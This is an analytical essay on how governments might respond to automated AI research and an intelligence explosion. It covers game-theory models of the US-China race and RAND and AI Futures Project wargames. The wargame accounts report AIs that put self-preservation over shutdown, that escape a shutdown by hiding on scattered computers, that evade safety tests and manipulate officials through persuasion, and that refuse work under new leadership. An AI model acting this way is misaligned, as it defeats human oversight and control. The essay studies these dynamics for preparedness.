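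Another route is regulation that would be sensible anyway, such as compulsory tests for alignment and dangerous abilities before release. These tests would miss models like Agent-3, which OpenBrain at first uses only internally, so a government concerned about automated research would have to require them earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think such rules would probably need international agreement, because without it they would help whichever country ignored them.

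The remaining route is to start the intelligence explosion sooner. If researchers find the easy software improvements now, AI will have fewer left to find all at once, and the feedback loop will reach its limits earlier. The fastest period would then be less extreme, and officials would have useful AI advisers for longer before the hardest decisions. But this would also shorten the time before the explosion begins, and most of the essay's other proposals depend on that time. A government that followed this advice without preparing could end up worse off. The route based on a lead has a similar problem, because the country has to race first and restrain itself later.

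### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI, made the best-known case for that order of events. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay from June 2024, he argued that AI could plausibly automate AI research by 2027, and he expected some form of government project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought that increasingly impressive models and fear of Chinese espionage would change the mood in Washington, much as the mood about Covid-19 changed within weeks in early 2020. He believed no start-up could handle superintelligence alone. The project might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with large arms manufacturers, and would not require formal nationalisation.

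Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that it would be disastrous if China got it first. He argued that a long lead would also help safety, because a project two years ahead could spend some months on alignment, while one only two months ahead could hardly stop at all. He therefore wanted officials to recognise the stakes so that the United States could protect its secrets, build data centres quickly and keep its lead.

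The arithmetic about leads is sound, but the argument also assumes that a government will use its lead to be cautious. An administration that has justified a huge project by citing the danger from China may find it hard to tell the public, or its own generals, that it should now let China catch up a little. In AI 2027's race ending, a growing lead makes the President less interested in a pause. Aschenbrenner's policy could give a government enough of a lead to slow down but make it less willing to do so.

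Government attention has since come more unevenly than Aschenbrenner expected. By December 2026 the leading American projects still belonged to competing private companies, though his dates for a government project had not passed. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog essay about influencing AI legislation after a crisis, describes how officials revoked an executive order on evaluating AI safety risks and narrowed the AI Safety Institute's mission, while some advisory bodies went dormant or closed. Then, in 2026, the administration suddenly halted the deployment of a Claude model. Aschenbrenner was right that officials could change their minds quickly, but in that case they restricted a company rather than taking over its research.

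*The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* predicts that AI will become a leading political issue only after companies have widely deployed human-level systems, and warns that hasty nationalisation for security reasons could entrench a concentration of power. If companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them, the public might start paying attention only after automated research is well under way. Officials would then have to design a government project in a hurry, with few people outside the companies able to advise them.

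### Plans made before a crisis

Warnings about AI compete with every other demand on a president's attention. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that national security leaders seldom choose their own priorities. Before the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush planned to reduce America's commitments abroad. Barack Obama was trying to withdraw from the Middle East when revolutions drew him back, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hopes of stable relations with Moscow. If an AI crisis displaces a president's other priorities in the same way, a contingency plan may be more useful than an early rule written for a different situation. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* likewise concludes that governments must develop the tools and plans for an AI crisis long before it arrives.

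American laws passed after earlier crises support this view. As *The Pre-Positioning Problem* recounts, Congress approved the 2008 bank rescue within days, based largely on a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months before. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 used surveillance proposals that had previously lacked enough political support. After hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds in 2020, Congress passed a cyberattack-reporting law that drew on recommendations published nine months before the hack became public.

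All these laws came from people with close relationships inside government, so an outside group with a good plan might have had much less influence. The surveillance proposals also show that governments in a crisis can adopt whatever proposals are ready, including measures that many people had resisted. A government that prepares only for racing will find it easier to race. In AI 2027, the White House's August plans for a threat to the American lead go much further than its plans for a rogue AI.

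*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would correct this by requiring a single American-led project to prepare for its own pause. The plan would apply if the project's board found a warning of imminent catastrophe credible and expected to have no safe way to continue for some time. Staff would also prepare for theft of the model weights and for threats of attack from a nuclear-armed country. The paper calls for plans as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, America's general plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. A pause plan that detailed could specify who would tell the Chinese government, how to use the idle chips and what evidence would allow work to resume.

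Preparing for one imagined crisis can leave a government unprepared for a different one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Britain, whose risk register ranked an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not anticipate a disease spread by people without symptoms and proved ineffective against Covid-19. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which could exclude an intelligence explosion until it was almost under way.

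Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with the capabilities a government needs across many scenarios. They define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model already in use. For each scenario, they ask whether a capability would help, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. Their scenarios cover loss of control, extreme concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks.

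In a small trial, the team judged that governments could seldom use a capability in time unless they had prepared it. Biological and cyber attacks were partial exceptions, since existing agencies could improvise some of the response. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities tested, so lacking just one could make the response fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful in the most scenarios. But the team judged that mobilising institutions could stop a crisis outright in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. Officials who are good at mobilising institutions could therefore feel prepared and still be unable to stop a crisis.

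These results are tentative because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. The method seems more useful than the percentages because it requires officials to say who would act, with what legal power and how fast. AI companies are apparently asking similar questions. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* names Anthropic and OpenAI among those running scenarios of a runaway AI.

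### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

A government with good plans still has to decide whether to use them while a rival keeps developing AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model this decision as a game between two identical countries. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to safety. The paper assumes that one of the two will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first.

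The winner receives a benefit *A* and the other country a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the country at the baseline pace wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Both countries lose *c* if either accelerates, because a rushed AGI could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. The table gives the expected payoff for each country.

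| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | Each: ½*A* + ½*B* | Country 1: *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*; Country 2: (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | Country 1: (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*; Country 2: *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | Each: ½*A* + ½*B* − *c* |

Suppose Country 2 stays at the baseline pace. Accelerating raises Country 1's chance of winning from ½ to 1 − *x*, which is worth (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but also brings about the cost *c*. Acceleration is the better reply if (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and restraint is better if it is smaller.

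In this model, if Country 2 accelerates, both countries suffer the loss *c* from the shared catastrophe whatever Country 1 does. Country 1 therefore always does better by accelerating too, gaining (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) however large *c* is.

In an invented example, winning is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 20% chance of winning. Accelerating too raises that chance to 50%, a gain of (0.5 − 0.2) × (100 − 20) = 24. The next table compares a shared cost of 10 with one of 40, giving Country 1's payoff first.

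| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Only Country 1 accelerates | 74, 26 | 44, −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50, 50 | 20, 20 |

With a cost of 10, Country 1 does better by accelerating, whether its rival holds back (74 rather than 60) or accelerates (50 rather than 26). The same is true for Country 2, so both accelerate and get 50, although each would get 60 if both held back. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back gives little assurance, because each country would gain by breaking it.

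With a cost of 40, accelerating against a restrained rival yields only 44, so two restrained countries now have no reason to start racing. But if both are already racing, neither has a reason to stop alone, since doing so would lower its payoff from 20 to −4. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both governments prefer mutual restraint, but each needs to be confident that the other will choose it.

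The expected damage also depends on how likely a government thinks a catastrophe is. If a catastrophe would do 400 units of damage, a government that puts the chance at 2.5% expects 10 units, and one that puts it at 10% expects 40. The best reply to a restrained rival changes at 24 units, which corresponds to a 6% chance. Two officials whose estimates differ by only a few percentage points could therefore reasonably recommend opposite policies.

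The amount of trust that restraint requires depends on the size of the loss. With a loss of 40, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival also holds back is more than 24 ÷ 40, or 60%. With a loss of 240, the chance only has to exceed 10%. Better inspections and a greater fear of catastrophe can therefore partly substitute for each other, but with a loss of 10, restraint would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to hold back.

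A government could also change the payoffs. If the winner in the first example had to give the loser 25 units, winning would be worth 75 and coming second 45. The gain from accelerating would fall to 0.3 × 30 = 9, just below the 10 units lost by accelerating, so restraint would become a stable choice without anyone becoming more afraid. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal to agree on sharing before the race has a winner, provided each side believes the other would share.

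Making society more resilient can make a race less harmful but also more tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend preparing to avoid disaster however AI develops, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. If such measures halved the loss from 40 to 20, two racing countries would get 40 each instead of 20. But a loss of 20 is below the threshold of 24, so two countries that had been holding back would be tempted to race. Frelinger and Mueller's approach looks best for governments that do not expect restraint to last.

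### Repeated choices and sabotage

Governments can revise their AI policy many times before anyone reaches AGI, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with several rounds. In each round AGI may arrive, and if it does not, both countries receive the ordinary benefits of their progress so far. A country may then hold back because careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime.

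If countries choose one pace and keep to it, the case for restraint depends on how near AGI seems. With the first example's cost of 10 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, restraint is stable if it brings at least about 1.6 more units of ordinary benefit per round than racing alone. That minimum rises to 14 units if the chance of AGI is 50%, and to 56 if it is 80%. A deal that was easy to keep while AGI looked distant could therefore collapse when automated research made it look close. With a cost of 40, however, a higher chance of AGI strengthens the case for restraint, because it also brings the catastrophe closer.

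Countries can also make restraint conditional. Each promises to stay at the baseline pace until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. This threat works only if cheating is detected while there is still time to punish it. A country that secretly accelerated and reached AGI in the same round would escape punishment. An intelligence explosion may bring years of progress in a few weeks, so inspectors would have to detect cheating very quickly.

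In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful about repeated play. He models the United States and China and finds that both settle on sabotaging each other, although cooperation would give them the highest economic growth. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make the contest less stable in his models. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment. Despite their different assumptions, both RAND papers find that governments have more reason to cooperate if they fear the technology itself as well as each other.

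In the game by Abraham and colleagues, neither country can stop or pause, because even the baseline pace leads to AGI. Only accelerated development brings the shared harm, whereas MIRI and other pessimists think that any superintelligence built with present methods would probably be disastrous. If the harm were the same at both speeds, it would cancel out of every comparison, and racing would be the better choice even for a government that expected a catastrophe. Such a government would need the option of stopping and some way to make its rival stop.

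Abraham and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Real countries may expect different benefits, the race has more than two participants, and a hasty developer might cause small accidents that turn the public against it and slow it down. Steven's scenario, in which NeuroMorph has to withdraw its model after the hospital deaths, shows how that could happen. The game-theoretic model is better suited to identifying the assumptions behind an argument for racing than to predicting what Washington or Beijing will do.

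### Whether a warning is enough

None of these writers expects a warning to change a government's course by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse come closest. They think officials who understood the danger earlier would have more time to plan, but they also want new institutions and more capable people in office. Aschenbrenner expected officials to ignore most warnings until the technology alarmed them, and then to go faster. The presidents Chorev and Predd describe changed course after events they had not planned for.

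The game helps explain why alarm can lead to racing. News that AI has automated AI research makes a catastrophe seem more likely, but it also makes winning seem more valuable. Suppose it raises the shared cost in the example from 10 to 40 and the value of winning from 100 to 180. The gain from accelerating becomes 0.3 × 160 = 48, which is still more than the cost, so a government that takes the danger four times as seriously would still race. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's hacking demonstrations affect officials in a similar way, and even after the leaked memo about Agent-4, the vote is close enough to go either way.

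Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that players in RAND's exercises who worried most about China wanted to speed up, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. A briefing that described only the model's abilities would probably strengthen the first group. To make the second group's case, officials would also need evidence about what the model might do against its developers' wishes and a realistic proposal for dealing with China.

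Even a convincing warning may fail if it reaches only one government. Suppose American officials come to believe the cost is 40 while Chinese officials still believe it is 10. China will accelerate regardless of what America does, so America's best reply is to accelerate too, for a payoff of 20 instead of −4. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize that governments should share information and verify each other's conduct. In Steven's scenario, Chinese leaders distrust the American verdict on Agent-4, but they might have trusted it more if their own scientists had helped run the tests.

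## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, people play the governments and decide what they want as the crisis unfolds, whereas game-theoretic models give each government fixed preferences. Other players lobby, bargain with and sometimes deceive the people playing governments. The AI Futures Project says such exercises informed both Plan A and AI 2027. Other organisations can use a form on the project's *About Us* page to ask to run the game or have the group run it for them.

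### How the game works

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, described one session in June 2025. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. The players acting as the US President and the President's chief of staff sat opposite him, and one person next to him represented the whole AI safety community. In other sessions, players have represented individual AI companies, China, Europe and America's NATO allies. Adler's group drew on their own experience in fields such as AI and national security, and a member of the AI 2027 team ran the game.

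Each round lasts 30 minutes and represents a few months, and a full session can take more than six hours. If a round covers three months, the President has ten minutes for each month of the crisis, minus the time other players use. The rules make AI abilities rise at the pace forecast in AI 2027, so playing the game cannot test whether limited compute would slow this down.

Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values, which may or may not match human values in a given game. His AI was not malicious, but it had to choose its own survival over the good of humanity if the two conflicted. An AI like that might give officials very little warning, because it has good reason to be helpful while people keep it running, and its interests clash with theirs mainly when somebody proposes to switch it off or replace it. A government might get its first clear evidence of misalignment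 when it orders a slowdown.

Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be, so the game may make a rogue AI look easier to beat than it would be. The game master's rulings can also distort the result, because they decide on the spot whether a hack, a treaty or a speech succeeds. One player who learned a lot from the exercise still complained that whether an inventive plan worked depended on how much time the game master had to think about it.

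Because dice affect the outcome, it is hard to judge a President's decision by how one game ends. The President may race and happen to have an aligned AI, or pause when the AI was already aligned. It would take many games to learn which choice was better.

### Presidents who act too late

An early session took place in November 2024 at The Curve, a conference for people with differing views about AI. *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a game set in 2026 in which he played OpenAI, making the choices he thought its chief executive, Sam Altman, would make. After the American AI projects merged, Altman lost the struggle to lead the new project on a die roll, and Mowshowitz had to continue as Elon Musk.

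At one point the company tried to raise its alignment concerns with the President. The woman playing the President, who was imitating Donald Trump, was distracted by geopolitics and did not respond. In AI 2027, OpenBrain does not try to tell the President about its concerns before the memo leaks.

The players did agree on a pause at the end. Mowshowitz thinks it was too loose to work by then, and that the AIs would presumably have prevented a stricter one. The game ended well only because the dice had given the AIs values very close to ideal morality. He considers misaligned AIs far more likely in such a scenario, and expects the game would have ended badly with them.

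He was also surprised by how strongly the players were inclined to trust the AIs. They handed decisions to the AIs without needing to be tricked, because each feared losing to a rival who did the same. A government could start racing this way without deciding to, as one department after another adopts AI advisers to keep up.

Players acted more forcefully in a Washington session based on AI 2027. They included well-known AI thinkers and people with government experience. According to *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, the AI openly went rogue, and the players responded with an international shutdown, unplugging all the servers. The shutdown took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers, and the players lost.

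The players reached that verdict by discussing their position at the end. Most agreed that the AI would probably find a way to expand its power, through hacking, manipulation or something they had not thought of. A player less convinced of a superintelligence's abilities might have called the game undecided, since an AI confined to a few computers has lost nearly all its compute. But the players had switched off every AI that might have helped them fight it. In Steven's scenario, the President terminates Agent-4 but keeps Elara-3, which leaves the government with a capable adviser when the crisis gets worse. A government planning a shutdown would need to decide beforehand whether to keep any systems running and how to tell which ones to trust.

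At The Curve, the company's concerns were not alarming enough to hold the President's attention. In Washington, nobody could ignore the danger, but the AI spread before the players finished responding.

In another game based on AI 2027, the AI itself slowed AI progress. The Trump administration and its allies had taken over the leading American company. Its AI broadly accepted the values its developers had written down but did not trust the new leaders to share them. It refused to help make AI more capable until people it trusted were in charge, although it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. One player thought the game unrealistic because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values. Still, the refusal suggests that a government that nationalises an AI company also needs the cooperation of the systems that do its research, a difficulty the White House in AI 2027 does not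 consider.

### One worried government

The rules can also fix a government's attitude in advance. One participant compared two such games they had played. In the first, which resembled Plan A, the American executive was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expects in reality. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. The pause worked, and the humans won easily.

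In the second game, "Optimal China", China's leaders were instead worried and competent, and found both an AI takeover and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The AI companies, Europe and the safety community behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life. The AI's goals came from a range that included aligned, misaligned and mixed ones, and this time the AIs won easily.

The rules of the first game made the American president want a pause, so the result is not evidence that a real president would choose one. The game tested what such a president could achieve, including whether other countries would join and whether the pause would hold, and the result was encouraging. The President at The Curve was free to ignore the danger and did so. That is at least some evidence about whether a warning would change a president's mind, though it depends on one player's impression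 of Trump.

Plan A's supporting material predicts that the Chinese Communist Party will change its position once the stakes are evident. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics and thinks it substitutes for an account of national interests. The two games with a worried government begin after the awakening has happened.

### Why Beijing had so little to offer

Each government's bargaining position depends on what it expects if the talks fail. In the Plan A game, without a deal, the United States would probably win the race, with some risk of an AI takeover, and China would probably lose. China was therefore willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

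China has no such advantage if it is worried and America is not. Even if China leads in AI safety and puts all its resources into closing the compute gap, it may still have nothing to offer America, which is ahead and sees no reason to stop.

An example with invented numbers helps show why. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100 units and an AI takeover is worth nothing to either country. In a race without a takeover, America has a 90% chance of winning, and the winner gets all 100 units. A pause removes the takeover risk, but America loses 10 units because of the delay and the chance that China will use it to catch up.

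If American officials put the takeover risk at 40%, racing is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 units to them. A pause is worth 90 units minus whatever they concede to China, so they would concede up to 36 units. If Chinese officials also put the risk at 40%, they expect only 0.6 × 10 = 6 units from racing and would accept any deal worth more than that. Both sides would therefore prefer a wide range of deals to racing.

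If American officials see no takeover risk, they value racing at 90 units, the same as a pause in which China gets nothing. They therefore have no reason to offer China even the 6 units it needs, however frightened Chinese officials are.

On these figures, American officials would offer China its minimum once they put the risk above about 7%. But in this game, China also refuses to accept American dominance. If it insisted on 30 units, American officials would agree only if they put the risk above one in three. The rules gave China's leaders a fear of an AI takeover, which makes them easier to satisfy, but also a fear of American dominance, which makes them harder to satisfy.

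America can also slow both countries by slowing itself because, as Kokotajlo argues in the interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox, Chinese progress largely derives from American progress. China can do much less to slow America by holding back, so it needs America's consent far more than America needs China's.

The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build up its compute or win over other countries. Kokotajlo agrees that China's position was difficult, but thinks it could have played more boldly. He would like to run the game again with a China that pushes harder for an early deal.

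In the invented example, China could do this with a credible threat that reduced the value of racing to America from 90 units to 70. China could then get up to 20 units, even from officials who saw no takeover risk. Russian and Chinese warnings of a nuclear response have roughly this effect in Steven's scenario. But a threat can also start a war, especially if the other side has only weeks to work out whether it is a bluff.

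China could instead try to convince American officials that the risk is real. Raising their estimate of it from zero to just over 7% sounds easier than threatening them, but they might well distrust evidence from a rival that would benefit from a pause. Starting early would also help, because American scientists could check the evidence before their government had to act on it.

At one point in "Optimal China", non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's AI compute. This made Taiwan more important, because its new chips became a larger share of the total. If Taiwan's monthly output equals 5% of the world's compute and strikes destroy four-fifths of that compute, the same output equals 25% of what is left. Governments that bomb data centres to gain time may therefore end up fighting over chip factories.

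### Persuasive advisers

The AI in "Optimal China" wanted power but observed some ethical limits. American companies' safety tests did not reveal this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would have avoided. A President who saw the results would have found little to worry about.

One of the AI's goals was to follow its developers' written rules, for which the players used OpenAI's Model Spec. To the extent that it did so, it put principles such as human rights ahead of the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, which came second. During a power struggle at an American company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote the prompt. Officials with only formal authority over the company might have found the AI following someone else's instructions.

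The AIs gained much of their influence through persuasion. Once they were capable enough, every important person needed AI advisers, and the AIs exploited conflicts between people to advance their own goals. Even an AI that follows its rules and accepts correction can become dangerous this way, because the people it influences may rewrite the rules to suit it. A government could lose the ability to choose a pause and not notice, because the officials who would order one would be asking the AIs for advice about it.

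The participant was not sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. Mowshowitz also found that the timing of superhuman persuasion had a large effect on the game. At The Curve, he argued with people who thought that the best human persuaders were already close to the limit. He answered that an AI could start by imitating those people, then take unlimited time to think, rehearse conversations against simulated listeners and avoid emotional mistakes. This is a good reason to doubt that human ability is the limit, but it does not show whether an AI could win over a president within months, which is roughly what the game requires.

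Another dispute concerns the number of AIs with separate goals. A reader of the participant's account expected thousands or millions, because copies of the same model can receive different instructions. The game included many minor AIs, but the five largest groups controlled about 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. One company's AIs made up about 20% of the total at first and slightly more than half at one point. A President who wanted a slowdown would then have to deal with only a few companies, but an AI that controlled half the world's compute would be harder to stop.

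### How the games tend to end

Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* adapted the exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement, who met in Warsaw in September 2025. Sentient Futures, which works on the welfare of all sentient beings, wanted to know whether campaigning methods would still work during rapid AI progress. The participants played governments, AI companies, food producers, campaigners and others for four rounds over three hours. The scenario began in January 2029, and American laboratories developed AGI after the second round.

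The players agreed to pause AI progress, but the agreement soon collapsed, and Sentient Futures does not explain why. America tightened its controls on chip exports, while China expanded its chip production and stockpiled food for a possible war. By the last round the world seemed close to a major war, and Sentient Futures reports that all its runs ended in escalation between the two countries. Most of the players knew more about animal advocacy than about arms control, and Sentient Futures cautions that the results depend on how well they could imitate their characters.

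One episode in the exercise supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's point that refusing to work gives AI researchers influence only while companies need them. Vegan employees at a leading AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked briefly, but once AGI could replace them, the American government ordered the company to fire them.

There seems to be no public tally of how the AI Futures Project's own sessions end. In *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Boeree and Kurganov (2025) refer to the many games that end with one person taking over the world. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's remark that players often agree to shutdowns too late, since a late shutdown might fail to stop either an AI or a person who already controls one. Neither remark includes a count, so neither can be used to estimate odds.

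The published accounts fit his remark about shutdowns. Players agreed to some form of pause or shutdown at The Curve, in Washington, in Warsaw and in the Plan A game. Only the Plan A pause clearly succeeded, and that game's rules specified a President who wanted one. However, players may be more likely to write about dramatic games, and people who spend a day on such an exercise are probably more worried about AI than most officials.

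Mowshowitz was curious to see more people from national security play. He had heard that the one earlier session with roughly that kind of player was "rather hopeful" in important ways. The players in the Washington session agreed to switch everything off, which gives some further reason to think that people with government experience would act on an obvious enough warning.

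## RAND's exercises with a simulated National Security Council

RAND seeks out national security officials for its Day After AGI exercises, in which current and former officials join policy analysts on a fictional committee of the National Security Council and advise the President during an AI crisis. Few published accounts of the AI Futures Project's game describe sessions with many national security officials.

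### Two hours and two turns

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions in which 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that prepares advice for the President. A facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Each player speaks for a department but does not have to imitate its actual head. An expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared and recommend what to do.

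In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse but sometimes moves in an unexpected direction instead, and the group advises the President again. Afterwards, the players reconsider their first-turn recommendations. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to ask what the government could have done to prevent it.

RAND sets each scenario 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that politics, technology and the country's weak points are much the same as today, except where the scenario changes them. The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, so busy people can take part and RAND can repeat a scenario with different groups. In October 2025 RAND's Rich Girven wrote that his team had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at 13 or 14 players per session. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the number of sessions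 has since reached the hundreds.

The AI Futures Project's game takes about three times as long and has people playing China, the companies and the AI. In RAND's version, all the players are on the American side, so nobody lobbies them, lies to them or responds if they propose talks with Beijing. RAND also writes both turns beforehand, so a group that recommends military action in the first turn gets the same second turn as a group that recommends patience. The exercises therefore show what advisers argue about at a decision point better than they show where that advice would lead.

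RAND runs these exercises because Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop through a series of crises. They think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly through policies made in advance. They want to know which questions officials will need answered in such a crisis, what capabilities those officials will wish they had, and which plans, or "playbooks", should be ready beforehand. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The players still have to advise the President, and in some scenarios this means choosing between a race and an agreement.

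### Two Moonshots: a Chinese programme and an American claim

Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, presents the choice closest to the one in AI 2027. In the first turn, as Predd and colleagues describe it, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company tells the government that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct support.

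AGI is not quite the same as automated AI research, but a system that could do any intellectual work people do could also do AI research. The players thus learn roughly what the White House learns in AI 2027, and from similar sources, since the intelligence agencies report on China and the company reports on itself. They learn it later, though, because OpenBrain briefs officials five months before it announces AGI, whereas the company in Two Moonshots comes forward only after crossing its threshold. That company comes forward partly because it wants help, and it might otherwise have kept quiet for longer.

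All the groups spend a whole turn on the Chinese programme before the company asks for support, so it is natural for them to see the company as an asset in a contest with China. A group that heard the company's claim first might have begun by asking whether the system was safe. RAND could test this by swapping the two turns.

The players had to assess several claims, some harder to check than others. Intelligence agencies normally handle questions like whether China has decided to spend the money, and they can look for chip purchases and new data centres. It is harder to judge whether $200 billion can produce AGI in a year, because that is a technical forecast, and experts in the United States could disagree about it even if they had the Chinese plans. The American company's claim seems easiest to test because officials could ask to examine the system. But they would first have to agree on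 what AGI means, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

The scenario differs in one detail in Girven's summary, where China announces its programme. Officials would then have to consider that China might have announced an ambitious deadline to impress its own public or frighten a rival, whereas if the decision were secret, they would have to rely on their sources.

The exercise gave the players no way to settle these questions, so they had to rely on their own judgement. They wanted the government to understand advanced AI much better, both at home and abroad, and to be able to work out quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that recurred across the six runs.

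Players spent much of the discussion on what was holding American companies back. They often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they looked for ways to give the laboratories proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Power stations usually take years to build, so looser energy rules would probably add little within China's 12-month timetable. Data could help almost at once, but training on it would make the theft of a model more damaging. If the government had allowed OpenBrain to train Agent-2 on classified material, the Chinese spies in AI 2027 might have stolen some of America's secrets along with the model.

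### What the players already believed

In Two Moonshots, players who feared China more than AI wanted to speed up and recommended ways to counter China's progress. Those who feared AI more wanted an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues call this an entente but do not equate it with a pause. It could presumably range from shared safety tests to a joint slowdown.

Everyone in a session heard the same briefing, so the disagreement probably came largely from what players already believed. A player worried about China would see a $200 billion programme as a reason to hurry, while a player worried about AI would see a second country about to build a dangerous system in haste, and a need for Washington to talk to that country soon.

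The players also disagreed about how much being first would matter. If the second country could catch up within a few months and the first had gained little that lasted, it would make no sense to risk a confrontation between nuclear powers to be first. The risk might look acceptable if the first country could dominate the other permanently. Predd and colleagues found that players' views on this affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but could make relations with China less stable. In the RAND model of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, the importance of being first corresponds to the difference between the winner's benefit and the loser's.

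An official could believe that AGI would be both decisive and dangerous. Kokotajlo holds roughly this view, which leads him to recommend a deal. But someone who shared it but thought China would never keep a deal might recommend racing as the lesser evil. An official's recommendation may therefore depend as much on whether they trust China as on what they believe about AI.

Players' estimates of how much time they had depended partly on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues explain that some definitions require a system to do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, while others stress the ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. Under the first kind of definition, the company has built something enormously valuable, and the government may have months to decide what to do about it. Under the second, an intelligence explosion could begin within weeks, so two advisers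 could accept all of the company's test results and still disagree about whether to act that evening.

Players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. That is worrying because those procedures let other departments object. An administration that skips them because it believes it has no time loses its best chance to hear that it may have more.

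### When officials depend on the developer

European officials had similar trouble judging a company's claims. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that used the Day After method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

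The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it. Any action against the company would mean admitting a mistake and undermining a strategic asset, which would do political and economic damage. The White House in AI 2027 ends up in much the same position with OpenBrain, but through security arrangements and a shared fear of China rather than public funding.

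The officials had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so they had to rely on risk assessments that the developer supplied voluntarily and that might have been biased. They also had no agreed point at which a wave of AI-assisted attacks became a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's advice to settle on thresholds beforehand. The need may be even greater for automated AI research, because cyberattacks have victims who complain, whereas a company's research multiplier could rise from 3 to 10 without anyone outside the company noticing.

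In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model, which anybody could download and run. It was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safeguards. The government had been able to pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that no longer helped because criminals could use the other model. Officials deciding whether to slow down a leading American company would likewise have to consider that the public release of a comparable model could quickly make their order pointless, even if China did nothing.

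The European players suggested using public funding and government contracts to get more information out of developers. This would fit Two Moonshots well, because the company's request for support gives Washington unusual bargaining power. Officials could make inspections a condition of any money, electricity or data. The American players did emphasise the need for a framework for dealing with AI companies, but a government that had to invent one during the crisis might rush to provide the support and leave the conditions for later.

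### Robot Insurgency: an attack with no known culprit

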